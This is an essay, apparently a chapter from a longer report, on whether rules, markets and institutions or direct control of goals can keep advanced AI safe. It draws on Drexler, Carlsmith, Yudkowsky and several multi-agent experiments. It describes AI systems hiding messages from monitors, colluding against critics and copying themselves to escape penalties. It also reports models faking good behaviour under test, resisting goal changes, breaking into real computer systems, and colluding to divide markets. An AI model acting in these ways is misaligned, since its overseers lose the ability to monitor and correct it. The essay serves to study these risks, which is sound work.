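If an agent avoids penalties only because its training leads it to treat them as bad, its goals matter regardless of how good the institutions around it are. Some researchers on advanced AI go further and hold that rules, measures and institutions can never replace control over a system's goals, because they all depend on advantages that people have over today's agents and may not keep. These researchers worry mainly about superintelligence, a system far better than people at almost every intellectual task.

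### How superior capability could defeat each method

An action rule works only while a person or a guard can tell what an act is. The guard in the POLIS study only had to look up where a file could go. Suppose a system proposes a new chip design with a hidden feature that would later give the system access to every machine containing the chip. Nobody would have listed that design as forbidden, and engineers who didn't understand it would be unable to tell it from a harmless one. An allow-list might block it, but would also block every good design the engineers didn't understand.

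Outcome evaluation works only if people survive the bad outcomes with their institutions intact. Volkswagen deceived American regulators for seven years, but the regulators could still prosecute the company and change their tests afterwards. If an AI system took over the computers or weapons that a government depends on, nobody could fine its operator or correct the next version. Even the remedies for firms that cannot pay for a very large harm depend on a working court.

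Sanctions work only if somebody is strong enough to impose them. In the earlier example, a penalty above $120 deterred a pricing agent that stood to gain $30 and faced a 25% chance of detection. If a cleverer agent cut that chance to 1%, the penalty would have to exceed $3,000. An agent that could copy itself to computers beyond the authority's reach would face no penalty, and escaping all later penalties would give it another reason to break the rules.

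According to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, these failures become critical when a system has an option that could end human control over it and nobody can block that option. People are then relying on the system's motives alone to make it reject the option. Intelligence by itself does not create this situation, since a brilliant system with no way to affect the world has no such option. But a more capable system finds such options in more places, and one that was extremely good at persuasion might be dangerous merely to talk to.

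An obvious answer is that the overseers will have powerful AI too, which could examine the chip design or search for the escaped copies. Whether that would protect people depends on how the AI systems treat each other and how they treat people.

### Voluntary cooperation and the orangutans

Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future*, takes the optimistic view that designers do not have to settle what AI systems should want. It treats civilisation as a superintelligence that already exists, because civilisation combines the knowledge of countless people and organisations to solve problems that none could solve alone. Nobody had to give civilisation the right goals, because each participant is small compared with the rest and gets more from trading with them than from fighting them. The US Constitution likewise gave officials limited powers and set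 institutions against each other, so that government could work without perfect rulers. On this view, an AI system that wants more resources is harmless if it can get them only by offering something that others freely accept.

The chapter also warns against trying to build a single all-powerful system, even one with good values. If a country with nuclear weapons believed that a rival was about to gain control of the world through AI, it would have a reason to attack first, whether or not such a system was possible.

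The Foresight Institute authors use the economic principle of comparative advantage to answer the concern that people might have little to offer much more capable systems. Under this principle, trade can be worthwhile even for someone who is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can produce 100 designs or inspect 100 sites in a day, while a person can produce one design or inspect 10 sites. If the system inspected 10 sites itself, it would produce 10 fewer designs. If it instead gives the person five designs for inspecting those sites, it comes out five designs ahead, and the person ends the day with five designs instead of one.

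This shows that both sides can gain from trade, but trade may not be the stronger side's best choice. If the land and electricity that support the person could run a second AI system, the first system could get another 100 designs a day by taking them. The person is then safe only if something stops the system from doing so.

Critics compare people living alongside advanced AI to orangutans. Voluntary trade has made most people better off, but orangutans cannot take part in it, and people have taken much of their forest. Orangutans have no place in the economy even though they can do things that people cannot. The critics doubt that people would keep their own place for long once AI is advanced enough. In chess, for instance, a human partner no longer improves the best programs.

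The analogy holds in one important respect. A balance of power protects only those who are part of it, so competition between two logging companies does nothing for the animals in the forest. But people would start from a much better position than orangutans did, because they own nearly everything, write the laws and are building the AI systems. Foresight attributes the mistreatment of animals to the lack of any framework for voluntary dealings between species, and argues that people can still set one up with AI.

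Peter McCluskey's *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a response to the book, looks for closer comparisons. Cats have done surprisingly well at getting people to feed them and pay their vets, but people also organise to have them spayed, without cats having any say. The Amish, a Christian community that limits its use of modern technology, have legal rights and can bargain, and they get lower medical fees because they can credibly promise not to sue. They are thriving in North America, but their culture died out in Europe. These cases suggest that weaker groups can do well for a long time, though partly on terms that the stronger side sets, which again makes the stronger side's values important.

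It is also unclear what "voluntary" would mean. A very persuasive system could get people to agree to trades they would regret. To prevent this, someone would have to judge which trades are good for people, which is much of the problem voluntary cooperation was supposed to avoid. Other harms involve no trade. McCluskey's example is waste heat from a huge population of AI systems, which could make the planet less habitable.

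The Foresight chapter accepts that the order it proposes could collapse if one participant grew nearly as large as the rest of the world combined. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, thinks many separate systems could have the same effect. They might read each other's code, agree on a common goal that gives each a share of what it wants, and act as one. The Foresight chapter also suggests that AI systems could use proofs about each other's code to cooperate better than people can. McCluskey doubts it would be so simple, because a system's values may not be written down in any readable form, and another system could not be sure which code was really running. He expects something between the two extremes and finds the uncertainty frightening.

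### Drexler: separate roles and bounded tasks

Eric Drexler, who proposed software markets with Mark Miller, thinks the whole debate relies on a misleading picture of AI as a group of beings with purposes of their own. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, pictures advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with its own task. Drexler's essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* explains how such services could handle a major project:

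- Competing systems propose plans and criticise each other's proposals.
- People choose a plan, with advice from systems that compete to find problems in it.
- Specialised agents carry out the plan in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule.
- Separate systems monitor spending, progress and compliance with the law, and report to people, who can revise the plan.

No system in this arrangement runs the whole project, and each task is bounded, with limited resources and an end. Arguments about dangerous AI often assume that almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay switched on and acquire resources. Drexler replies that this applies to open-ended goals. A translation program may need to know a lot about chemistry, history and human motives, but its task is over when it returns the translated text. Drexler also distinguishes taking part in research from setting its objectives and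 monitoring it. People can do the last two from outside the fast-moving work, so human oversight doesn't have to slow everything down.

The plan would fail if the systems secretly worked together. One system might hide a trap in a proposal while the critics kept quiet about it. Drexler wants to make such collusion a losing strategy, so that even a purely selfish system would expect it to fail.

Suppose each critic has a 70% chance of missing a trap. If ten critics work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or less than 3%. But if all ten run on the same model and always behave alike, the chance is still 70%. Drexler's conditions are largely ways to make the critics more independent, which brings the chance closer to 3%.

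| Condition that disrupts collusion | How to create it | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Many participants | Use several proposers and critics for each question | This costs more, and copies of one model add little |
| One defector can spoil the plot | Let any critic raise the alarm | People must be able to tell true warnings from false ones |
| Diverse participants | Give systems different training histories and opposing objectives | A few companies train most leading models, often in similar ways |
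| Limited communication | Allow only the channels that the work requires | Systems can hide messages in permitted text |
| Single decisions | Use fixed models that keep no memory between problems | Agents need memory to carry out long projects |
| Little shared knowledge | Give each system only the information its task requires | Critics may need the wider picture to recognise a harmful plan |

The objection about hidden messages has experimental support. The Foresight chapter describes a test in which an AI system had bad inside news about Microsoft that it was not supposed to reveal. When someone asked about investing in the company, it replied with a remark about clouds on the horizon. This meant little to human observers, but a second AI system decoded the warning and used it in its investment advice. Agents in OpenAI's July 2026 test also found a channel that nobody had meant them to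 use.

Memory is a problem for a different reason. Drexler's original argument was about systems that answer questions, which they can often do without a record of earlier conversations. But agents that carry out a plan may deal with each other for months and see what the others do. Drexler lists such repeated dealings among the conditions that make collusion easier. The argument is therefore stronger for systems that propose and criticise plans than for agents that execute them.

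Drexler also considers a worst case in which isolated superintelligent systems work out that others like them must exist and decide to collude without communicating. He replies that such systems would also work out that some of the others had opposing roles and that a deception would probably fail. This is a good answer if the systems cannot verify each other's intentions, but the risk of betrayal would be much smaller if they could read each other's code, as Yudkowsky expects.

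McCluskey objects that developers may not bother with these precautions. The burden seems bearable, but a typical developer would not accept it unless already worried about collusion. He estimates a 50% chance that Drexler's ideas would provide enough time to find a more stable solution with superintelligent advice.

Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* calls further progress on alignment extraordinarily important, partly because better-aligned systems are more useful, and useful AI will be needed for safety. But Drexler argues that safety doesn't have to wait for a breakthrough, and that even perfect alignment would not be enough, since people could still build harmful systems through malice or incompetence.

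### Can training guarantee a system's goals?

The clear advantage of direct control over the alternatives is that if a system is not inclined to escape its rules, nobody has to be strong enough to enforce them. But developers still have to understand the system's behaviour well enough to reward the right actions, and they may get only one chance to find out whether they succeeded.

Pierucci and colleagues argue that training cannot guarantee a system's goals, because many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. In one experiment they review, a program opened chests with keys where there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting another key was always useful. When researchers reversed the proportions, the program still collected every key, although it could use only half of them. It was as skilful as before but was pursuing the wrong goal.

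A more capable system could make the problem worse. Even one whose only goal was to calculate more digits of pi would have a use for extra computers and a reason to avoid being switched off. If it could predict that bad behaviour would lead its developers to change its goals, it could behave well until it had a chance to escape. Pierucci and colleagues also cite work in which standard safety training failed to remove deceptive behaviour that a model had already learned.

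Some conclude that safety should rest on institutions rather than on training. Supporters of direct control can use the same argument against institutions, because an agent that deceives its trainers may also deceive the monitors that institutions depend on.

The events of summer 2026 support the basic worry. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses the AISI incident and three others in which its models broke into real computer systems. The company blames failures of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both faults in earlier reports on its models, so identifying them had not been enough to remove them.

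Training can work most of the time even if it comes with no guarantee. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith complains that people often count a model's bad behaviour in a new situation as evidence that alignment is hard, without counting good behaviour as evidence that it is easier. However, working most of the time is not good enough when a mistake can't be undone.

### Proposals for safe motivations

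Carlsmith calls this difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". A developer can test a system in situations where failure would be harmless, but not by giving it a real opportunity to seize control. His outline of a solution has four steps:

1. Get the system to follow instructions in every situation where people can test it safely.
2. Make sure that it is not faking good behaviour in those tests.
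3. Establish that it will also follow instructions when it has a real chance to do catastrophic damage.
4. Write instructions that rule out such damage.

Carlsmith considers the last step comparatively easy, because sabotage and seizing power would violate almost any sensible instructions. The other three require major scientific progress, much of which he hopes AI will help to produce. He is not sure the outline counts as a plan. The first step is already hard with present systems. Users can still trick models into breaking their rules, even though developers can recognise the bad behaviour, the models can behave well, and the tests are safe.

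Developers have some advantages over anyone trying to predict a person. They can put the same model through a huge number of situations and change one detail at a time, as AISI's investigators did when they replayed the attack on the software project. They can also repeat the tests after each change in training. But they cannot test how a system would behave if it were much cleverer, and a system that recognises a test can behave differently during it.

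Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much more pessimistic. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that training will leave a superintelligence with a tangle of strange drives, and that it would cause a catastrophe by pursuing them. Carlsmith thinks they may well be right about the strange drives, but that developers can aim for something less demanding than perfect values. A cashier can choose not to steal from the till without sharing the owner's hopes for the shop. A system could also have odd preferences about the future and still refuse to deceive people or to resist being shut down.

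In Carlsmith's account, several features of a system's motives can keep it from going rogue. It may have little use for power, be content with what it can get by permitted means, be averse to the methods a takeover would require, or fear the consequences of failure. Strange goals are most dangerous when they make a system want power for the long term, so Carlsmith would avoid giving systems long-term goals beyond those needed to follow instructions.

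Carlsmith also points out that language models learn what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness" early in training, whereas evolution could not make early humans aim to spread their genes because they had no concept of genes. Learning human concepts early makes it more likely that those concepts will shape a model's motives, although a model can understand honesty without caring about it. Even so, Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange, smarter-than-human systems to refuse power. If people must rely on them this way, he wants a quick move to a safer arrangement.

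### The state of interpretability

If developers could read a model's goals directly, they would have less need to infer them from its behaviour. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. At any moment, a model's internal state consists of long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers try to work out what these numbers represent.

*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts the field's successes and setbacks. Researchers hoped to find one artificial neuron for each concept, but models don't work that way. In 2023 they had more success with combinations of neurons, including one in a very small model that seemed to represent God. The methods then struggled with full-sized models. Different teams found different combinations in the same model, and one that supposedly represented God might respond to anything vaguely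 religious, or to text with no obvious connection. Lie detectors based on these combinations generally did no better than simpler ones.

Two leading teams have since changed course. Google DeepMind's team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. Anthropic's team had also aimed for a full account of how models work, but Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that it now concentrates more on research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The work has become more urgent because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

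One promising method translates a model's activations into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two copies of the model being studied. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the original numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so a description that omits important information tends to score badly. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so. Anyone checking for faked good behaviour would want to know about such cases.

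However, the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true. A description could contain a plausible falsehood and still help the second copy reconstruct the numbers, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Such tools can give evidence about what a model represents at a particular moment, but nobody can yet use them to certify what it would do if it had a real chance to seize power.

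### What the position denies and what it can accept

The case for direct control therefore does not depend on it already working. Direct control currently fails its own test for systems that could cause irreversible harm. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build superintelligence with present methods. Carlsmith hopes that developers can make moderately capable systems safe enough to help with the next generation. Drexler objects to restrictions that assume only a breakthrough in alignment can make AI safe.

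Advocates of keeping control of the systems themselves argue that outside constraints cannot be enough for a system that can defeat them. They also argue that good behaviour under threat of a penalty does not show how a system would behave without the threat, and that a balance of power among AI systems would not automatically protect people.

All of this is compatible with guards, hidden tests, liability and well-designed markets. For an agent that processes invoices, whose mistakes people can detect and reverse, a guard and a fine may be enough whatever the agent's goals. For more capable systems, the same measures can limit the damage from imperfect training, expose faults while they are small and restrain operators who would misuse an obedient system. Carlsmith wants developers to control a system's options as well as its motives.

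Supporters of direct control can accept Drexler's division of roles as a further safeguard. They disagree with him about whether it could reliably prevent any system or group of systems from gaining an option that people could not block. If it could, people would not have to trust any one system's motives, but otherwise their safety would depend on the systems' goals when such an option appeared.

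## Whether good collective behaviour comes from the rules or from the agents

Researchers cannot yet test whether outside rules would constrain a superintelligence, but they can test what makes groups of today's agents behave well. Designers can set the right conditions instead of controlling each agent if good behaviour depends mainly on the rules, but not if it depends mainly on the agents' dispositions, meaning what they tend to aim for and how they treat others.

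People who emphasise rules point to groups in which every agent does its job and the result is still bad. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) imagines three AI booking services that make phantom reservations so that their users are sure of a table. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people cannot get dinner while tables stand empty. More obedient agents would not help, because each service already did what its users wanted. Requiring a deposit on every booking might. People who emphasise agents reply that no rule covers every situation, and that what happens in the situations left uncovered depends on which agents are acting. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* proposes studying which properties of agents cause good or bad joint outcomes.

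If rules matter more than agents' dispositions, changing only the rules should change behaviour a great deal, and in the same direction for any competent model, while replacing the models should change little. If dispositions matter more, well-disposed agents should behave well even under poor rules, and badly disposed agents should find ways around good ones. The effect of a rule may also depend on which agents are subject to it, in which case a rule could be called safe only for particular agents.

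### The Cournot market experiment

In January 2026, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues published an experiment that kept the agents the same and changed the rules. A language model runs each of two firms. Like the two sellers, the firms choose how much to supply each round, but here there are two products. The agents cannot send each other messages, but they see past prices and quantities and keep notes from round to round.

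The danger is that the firms divide the market between them. In the earlier study that the experiment replicates, one firm could make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the other firm had the opposite costs. Each product's price in dollars was 100 minus half its total supply. If the firms compete, each sells about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earns about $1,444 a round. If each sells only its cheaper product, it can supply 60 units at $70 and earn $1,800.

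The experiment had three regimes. In one, the agents had no rules beyond those of the market itself. In another, their written instructions banned collusion, dividing the market and holding back output. In the third, the governance graph applied, with its warnings, fines and suspensions. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. On the figures above, even the lowest rate would cost a firm in a divided market $630, well over the $356 it gains from the division.

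Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used three models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They paired each model with itself and with each of the others, which made six pairings, and ran each pairing 15 times under each regime.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion (of 90) | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
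| Average on a scale from 0 to 4 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

Enforced rules reduced collusion in all six pairings, as the rules view predicts. The written ban had no reliable effect. With Grok-4 Fast in both firms, average collusion fell from 3.2 to 2.4 under the ban, but with GPT-5 Mini it rose from 2.9 to 3.6. The pairings also differed more from each other under the ban than under enforcement. The outcome seems to depend more on the agents' dispositions when a rule relies on them to follow it.

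The size of the improvement is harder to interpret, because the monitor punished much the same behaviour that the researchers measured. The collusion scale depends on how far each firm specialises and how far one firm dominates each product. The monitor also looked for these signs, and it sent the firms notices telling them to diversify. Two agents could therefore improve their score by each selling some of both products while keeping prices high. For example, the two sellers who each hold back to 22.5 units have equal market shares, so they would not count as colluding on this scale. Profits fell by 16%, but some of that fall came from the fines.

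The enforced regime also gave the agents more information than the ban did, including their current standing and how to recover it, so the comparison does not separate the effect of this information from the effect of the fines. The institution issued 427 fines and had to act at least once in 81 of the 90 runs, so the agents did not simply read the rules and comply.

### Why a written rule failed here but worked in POLIS

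In the POLIS file-sharing study, a detailed written rule was enough to prevent every violation. Several differences between the experiments could explain this.

Agents gave up much less by obeying the rule in POLIS. An agent that got approval lost only one point in ten, whereas a firm that stops dividing the market loses about a fifth of its income every round. The POLIS rule was also easier to apply. An agent can tell whether it is about to send a particular file to a particular firm, but to avoid restricting output "below competitive levels", it has to work out what those levels are. It is normal for a firm to sell more of what it makes cheaply, and competing firms would do this too, though to a lesser degree.

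The market agents also had conflicting instructions. Their main prompt told them to maximise long-run profit, and the ban itself told them to choose the quantities that would maximise their own firm's profit. An agent might reasonably have concluded that it was following its instructions. Finally, the market agents saw over many rounds which quantities were most profitable, while a POLIS task ended within six moves.

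No experiment has varied these differences one at a time. A researcher could start with my guess, since it would be easy to test. They could remove the profit instruction from the ban, or state the competitive quantities in it, and see whether collusion falls.

### Who bears the loss

In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) varied both the rules and the models. In Chen's game, three agents hold 12 units of resources between them and have three rounds to contribute a required amount to a common fund. If they reach it, the game ends and the survivors keep what they have left. If the fund is still short after the last round, everyone dies. ("Death" stands for consequences such as shutting an agent down.) The five rules differ in who dies when an earlier round falls short. Chen ran 33,924 games with seven populations, each based on a different model, across 228 combinations of resources and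 required amounts.

Suppose three agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units, the fund needs 10, and the poorest agent dies after a failed round. All three can survive if they pay in 10 of their 12 units. But if nobody pays at first, the agent with 1 unit dies, and the other two still have 11 units, enough to fill the fund and save themselves. The poorest agent cannot prevent this, since its single unit makes almost no difference. The agent with 5 units has a reason not to pay early, because if it paid everything and the round still failed, it would become the poorest.

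Making the richest agent die instead can be worse for everyone, even though it seems kinder to the weak. If nobody contributes in the opening round, the agent with 6 units dies and its units leave the game. The survivors have 6 between them, so they can't reach 10 and die too. The richest agent could prevent this by contributing early, but it could also contribute just 2 units, which would make the agent with 5 the richest and the next to die.

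| Who dies after a failed round | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Range across all seven populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody until the end, then everyone | 41% | 23% | 0% | 0–41% |
| An agent at random | 16% | 40% | 21% | 9–40% |
| An agent the others vote out | 18% | 76% | 47% | 8–76% |
| The poorest agent | 48% | 71% | 46% | 15–71% |
| The richest agent | 9% | 37% | 58% | 9–58% |

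The percentages are the average share of agents that died. Within each population, changing only the rule changed this share by 22 to 58 percentage points, which is strong evidence that rules matter. But changing only the model, under a single rule, changed it by 31 to 68 points. The rule that the richest agent dies was the safest for Gemini 3 Pro but the most dangerous for Claude Haiku 4.5. For the other six populations, the safest rule was to let nobody die until the end.

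A designer therefore cannot pick the best rule without knowing which models it will apply to, and a model update may change which rule is best. Under the rule that the poorest agent dies, deaths were 19% with Claude 3.5 Haiku and 46% with the later Haiku 4.5. Some bad rules are easier to identify, such as this one, which was not clearly the safest for any population in any of the 228 combinations.

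Chen also tested the wording on GPT-5.1, in a smaller set of games. In a single-round version, the poorest agent died in 81% of games when the instructions included a sentence naming the poorest as the one at risk, and in 22% when Chen deleted that sentence but still applied the rule. Chen concludes that the targeting comes from naming the victim rather than from the payoffs. But without the sentence, agents also don't know whom a failed round will kill, so they cannot plan around it. When Chen kept the information and only made the language less dramatic, the rate hardly changed. Over three rounds, agents without the sentence often worked out the rule from the first death, and the poorest died in 65% of games. The agents seem to be responding to an incentive once they know about it, more than to the phrasing.

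Changing the agents' goal also helped, but not enough. The standard instructions told each agent to survive and become the richest. With a cooperative goal instead, the poorest died in 68% of games, down from 87%.

### CoopEval: selfish agents that cooperate

Chen's agents had to accept whatever rule they were given. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, let agents help to design some of the arrangements that bound them. They gave six models four standard dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, and told every model to maximise its own points. With no arrangement in place, the newer models almost always took the selfish option. The researchers then compared four mechanisms:

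- **Repetition.** The same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but can see how a new partner has behaved.
- **Mediation.** Players can hand their move to a mediator whose plan everyone knows in advance.
- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments to each other that depend on what each one does.

In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. A lone defector earns 3 and its victim earns nothing. If the players sign a contract under which anyone who defects gives the other 2 points, a lone defector ends up with 1 point and its victim with 2, so each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does. A mediator can achieve something similar by cooperating for both players if both delegate, and defecting for a player who delegates alone. Anyone who stays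 out to defect then earns 1 point instead of 2.

The agents themselves proposed the contracts and mediators and voted on them. The table shows the average payoff on a scale from 0, where everyone defects, to 100, where everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After better earners replace worse ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 23 | not measured |
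| Reputation, partners' own record only | 32 | not measured |
| Repetition | 59 | 99 |
| Mediation | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | 80 | 100 |

The right-hand column comes from a simulation in which users keep switching to whichever models earn the most. This pressure drives out cooperators when there is no mechanism, but drives out models that cooperate badly when there is one. The models mostly justified their choices by their own gain, so good rules can evidently produce cooperation among agents that were not instructed to care about each other.

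But under repetition, the score rose from 59 to 99 as the mix of agents changed, while the rules stayed the same. Tewolde and colleagues also proved that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all support cooperation as an equilibrium, although universal defection also remains an equilibrium. Under mediation, the two versions of Gemini 3 Flash scored about 86, while GPT-4o scored 24 and often failed to delegate. Under reputation, agents cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, which undermines the reason for tracking reputation.

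The ranking of mechanisms may not hold in richer settings. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) had 18 agents barter three goods over 200 rounds while a growing number of programmed cheats joined the market. Mediation again did well, raising honest agents' total benefit 29% above that of a market where agents could only talk. A version of the governance graph raised it by only 7%, and contracts, the best mechanism in *CoopEval*, lowered it by 7%. Under contracts, agents saw the penalty clauses as a risk and made less than a quarter as many trades. Ng and Shen ran each mechanism once, so the small differences could be chance, but the collapse in trading under contracts is unlikely to be.

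### The gap that contracts leave

A contract can reward or punish only what someone can verify. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) argues that, because of this limit, rules alone cannot get the best results from a group of selfish agents.

They start by sorting all the situations that might arise into sets that the contract cannot tell apart. The contract has to treat every situation in a set alike, even if the best thing to do differs between them. For a mechanism *M*, the loss is

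Δ(*M*) = average of [ *W*\* − *W*(*M*) ]

where *W*\* is the highest total payoff the group could achieve in a situation, and *W*(*M*) is the total payoff in the best equilibrium that selfish agents can reach under *M*. The theorem assumes that, under every available mechanism, there is some chance of a situation in which none of the best joint choices is an equilibrium. It concludes that Δ(*M*) is then above zero for every mechanism.

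The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that selfish agents sometimes cannot reach the best result, since their average must then fall short of it. The important question is how often the assumption holds. Huang and colleagues think it usually does, because many things are impossible or too expensive to verify. They accept that it fails when a contract can cover everything relevant or tie unlimited payments to the right outcome.

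Suppose two agents each write half of a program. Whoever enforces their contract can check that each half arrives, but not how carefully it was tested. Careful testing takes 3 points from the agent that does it and gives both agents 2 points each. If both test, each gains 1 point overall. But an agent that skips its own tests saves 3 points and loses only 2, so two selfish agents would both skip them, even if the contract fined late delivery.

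Huang and colleagues propose agents that also care about the group. Such an agent maximises

*V* = *u* + λ*W*

where *u* is its own payoff, *W* is the total payoff of everyone in the game, and λ (lambda) is the weight it gives to that total. In the example, testing changes *u* by −1 and *W* by +1, so an agent will test if λ is greater than 1. Huang and colleagues show that agents with a large enough λ can reach the best joint result in the dilemmas they study, including where contracts fail.

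They tested the idea with five models, combining each of three kinds of contract with each of three kinds of instruction. In one set of games, agents in a prisoner's dilemma also chose between high and low effort, and no contract could take that choice into account. A score of 100 means the agents reached the best joint result every time.

| Instruction to the agents | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
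|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 0 | 10 | 39 |
| No instruction either way | 9 | 89 | 87 |
| Maximise the group's payoff | 99.5 | 100 | 99.9 |

Selfish agents under an enforced contract scored 61 points lower than group-minded ones. When Huang and colleagues removed the hidden choice of effort, the gap was only 16 points and could have been chance, which fits the theory well. However, models that weren't told to be either selfish or group-minded came within 13 points of the best score once they had a contract, so the large gap applies to agents told to be selfish. The bottom row shows that models follow an instruction to maximise the group's payoff, but it doesn't show that developers can train a concern for others that lasts under temptation.

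In the middle column, the same models largely kept an unenforced agreement when they had no instruction to be selfish, but largely ignored it when they were told to be. The order to maximise profit may therefore be a large part of why the written ban failed in the Cournot market.

In a longer game about a shared fishing pond, the contracts were weak partly because of the agents that wrote them. The agents set catch limits too low and seldom renegotiated, and enforced contracts did not increase the total catch. Selfish agents still tried to exceed the limit in 28% of rounds. Better drafting could fix part of this weakness without changing the agents' motives.

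Huang and colleagues warn that a single selfish agent can exploit group-minded agents and cause a collapse, so agents would need some way to verify each other's motives. Operators may also prefer agents that put the operator's interests ahead of the group's. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* points out that prosocial instructions and training help only when providers and users choose to deploy them.

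It also matters whom the agent counts as part of the group. If the two sellers cared only about their combined profit, they would behave exactly like the cartel. Customers would benefit only if *W* included them, and someone would have to ensure that it did.

### Cooperation for gain or from concern

Two agents can cooperate equally well for different reasons. An agent that cooperates for gain will probably stop when nobody can reward it for cooperating or find out that it has stopped. One that cares about its partner may continue, but may also help that partner against everyone else. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) tried to tell these motives apart by changing the agents' circumstances and observing their behaviour.

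In one simulation, an agent chooses between packages of work that pay credits to itself and to another agent. Each agent owes 10 credits a round for its computing costs and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. In some runs the choice stays private, and in others future partners will see it. Publicity makes generosity more profitable but changes nothing about the other agent, so an agent that becomes more generous in public is acting at least partly for gain.

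GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became more generous in public, though both also showed some concern that did not depend on reward. Claude Fable 5.1 valued most other agents' credits as highly as its own, and publicity made little difference. It was less generous towards an agent that spent its spare credits on video games, and more willing to let that agent shut down.

Small changes of wording had large effects. Perrault and Wilder told GPT-5.6 Sol that the other agent had a copy of its entire conversation, and called that agent either its "continuation" or a "fork". The model often accepted its own shutdown to earn 10,000 credits for a continuation, but almost never for a fork. The model also became much more selfish when told that this was a repeated evaluation scored by average credits. Perrault and Wilder therefore do not expect the results to predict behaviour in other settings. Some models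 also mentioned that they might be in a test. GLM 5.3 did so in 19% of ordinary responses, and GPT-5.6 Sol in only four of 400. The true rates of suspicion may be higher, since a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

Asking models for their reasons does not reliably reveal their motives. The summaries of GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning sometimes left out a motive that its choices showed. Designers need to know the motive to choose a remedy. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that some models withheld help even when they lost nothing by helping and their instructions told them to cooperate. Tiny rewards improved cooperation in models that understood the task but would not help, while models that tried and failed needed clearer procedures.

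### An experiment that could settle it

The existing experiments suggest that good collective behaviour depends on both the rules and the agents. Enforced rules can greatly change how selfish agents behave, especially when a monitor can see the harmful act. But the same rule can be safe for one model and deadly for another, and agents' dispositions matter most where the rules cannot constrain them. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small games with a few agents, and the researchers mostly changed dispositions by editing a prompt or swapping one commercial model for another. Swapping models changes the agents' skill as well as their motives.

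A better experiment would start with one base model and train four equally skilled versions of it. One version would pursue its own profit, another would care about the rival firm, and another would care about customers too. The last would look for ways round the rules while appearing to comply. Researchers would test each version, and mixtures of them, in a market with no rules, one with a written ban and one with enforced sanctions. They would fix the sanctions before training the agents. They would judge the results by what customers pay and the quality they receive, and the monitor would not use either measure to detect offences. Some of that quality would be invisible to the monitor, like the careful testing in the software example.

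Conditions could replace control of each agent in markets of that kind if customers did about equally well with all four versions under enforced sanctions, but not if they did well only with the version that cares about customers. Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment with more capable models, because a rule that holds against today's evasive agent might fail against its successor.

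## Whether groups of AI agents correct their errors or drift

If better agents can defeat a rule that works today, people can't design the conditions once and leave them alone. Supporters of designed conditions therefore rely on self-correction, both in the rules and among the agents. The alternative is drift, in which errors pile up or the group's aims move away from what people wanted without anyone choosing this.

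### The four steps of correction

Suppose a company runs a thousand sales agents that share notes, and one of them records the price of a $100 part as $10. To repair the mistake, the group has to do four things:

1. Notice the error. Some agent or person has to compare the price with a source other than the shared notes, and must have a reason to speak up.
2. Trace it. Records have to link the bad sales to the note, and the note to every agent that copied it.
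3. Stop or reverse it. Someone needs the authority to halt sales and the means to cancel the orders.
4. Change the rule. Someone has to work out why the note went unchecked and, for example, make agents confirm prices against the official list.

The faster an error spreads, the less time there is for all of this. If every agent with the wrong price passes it to one more agent each hour, 256 agents will have it after eight hours and all thousand after ten. A manager who looks at the sales once a day will probably be too late.

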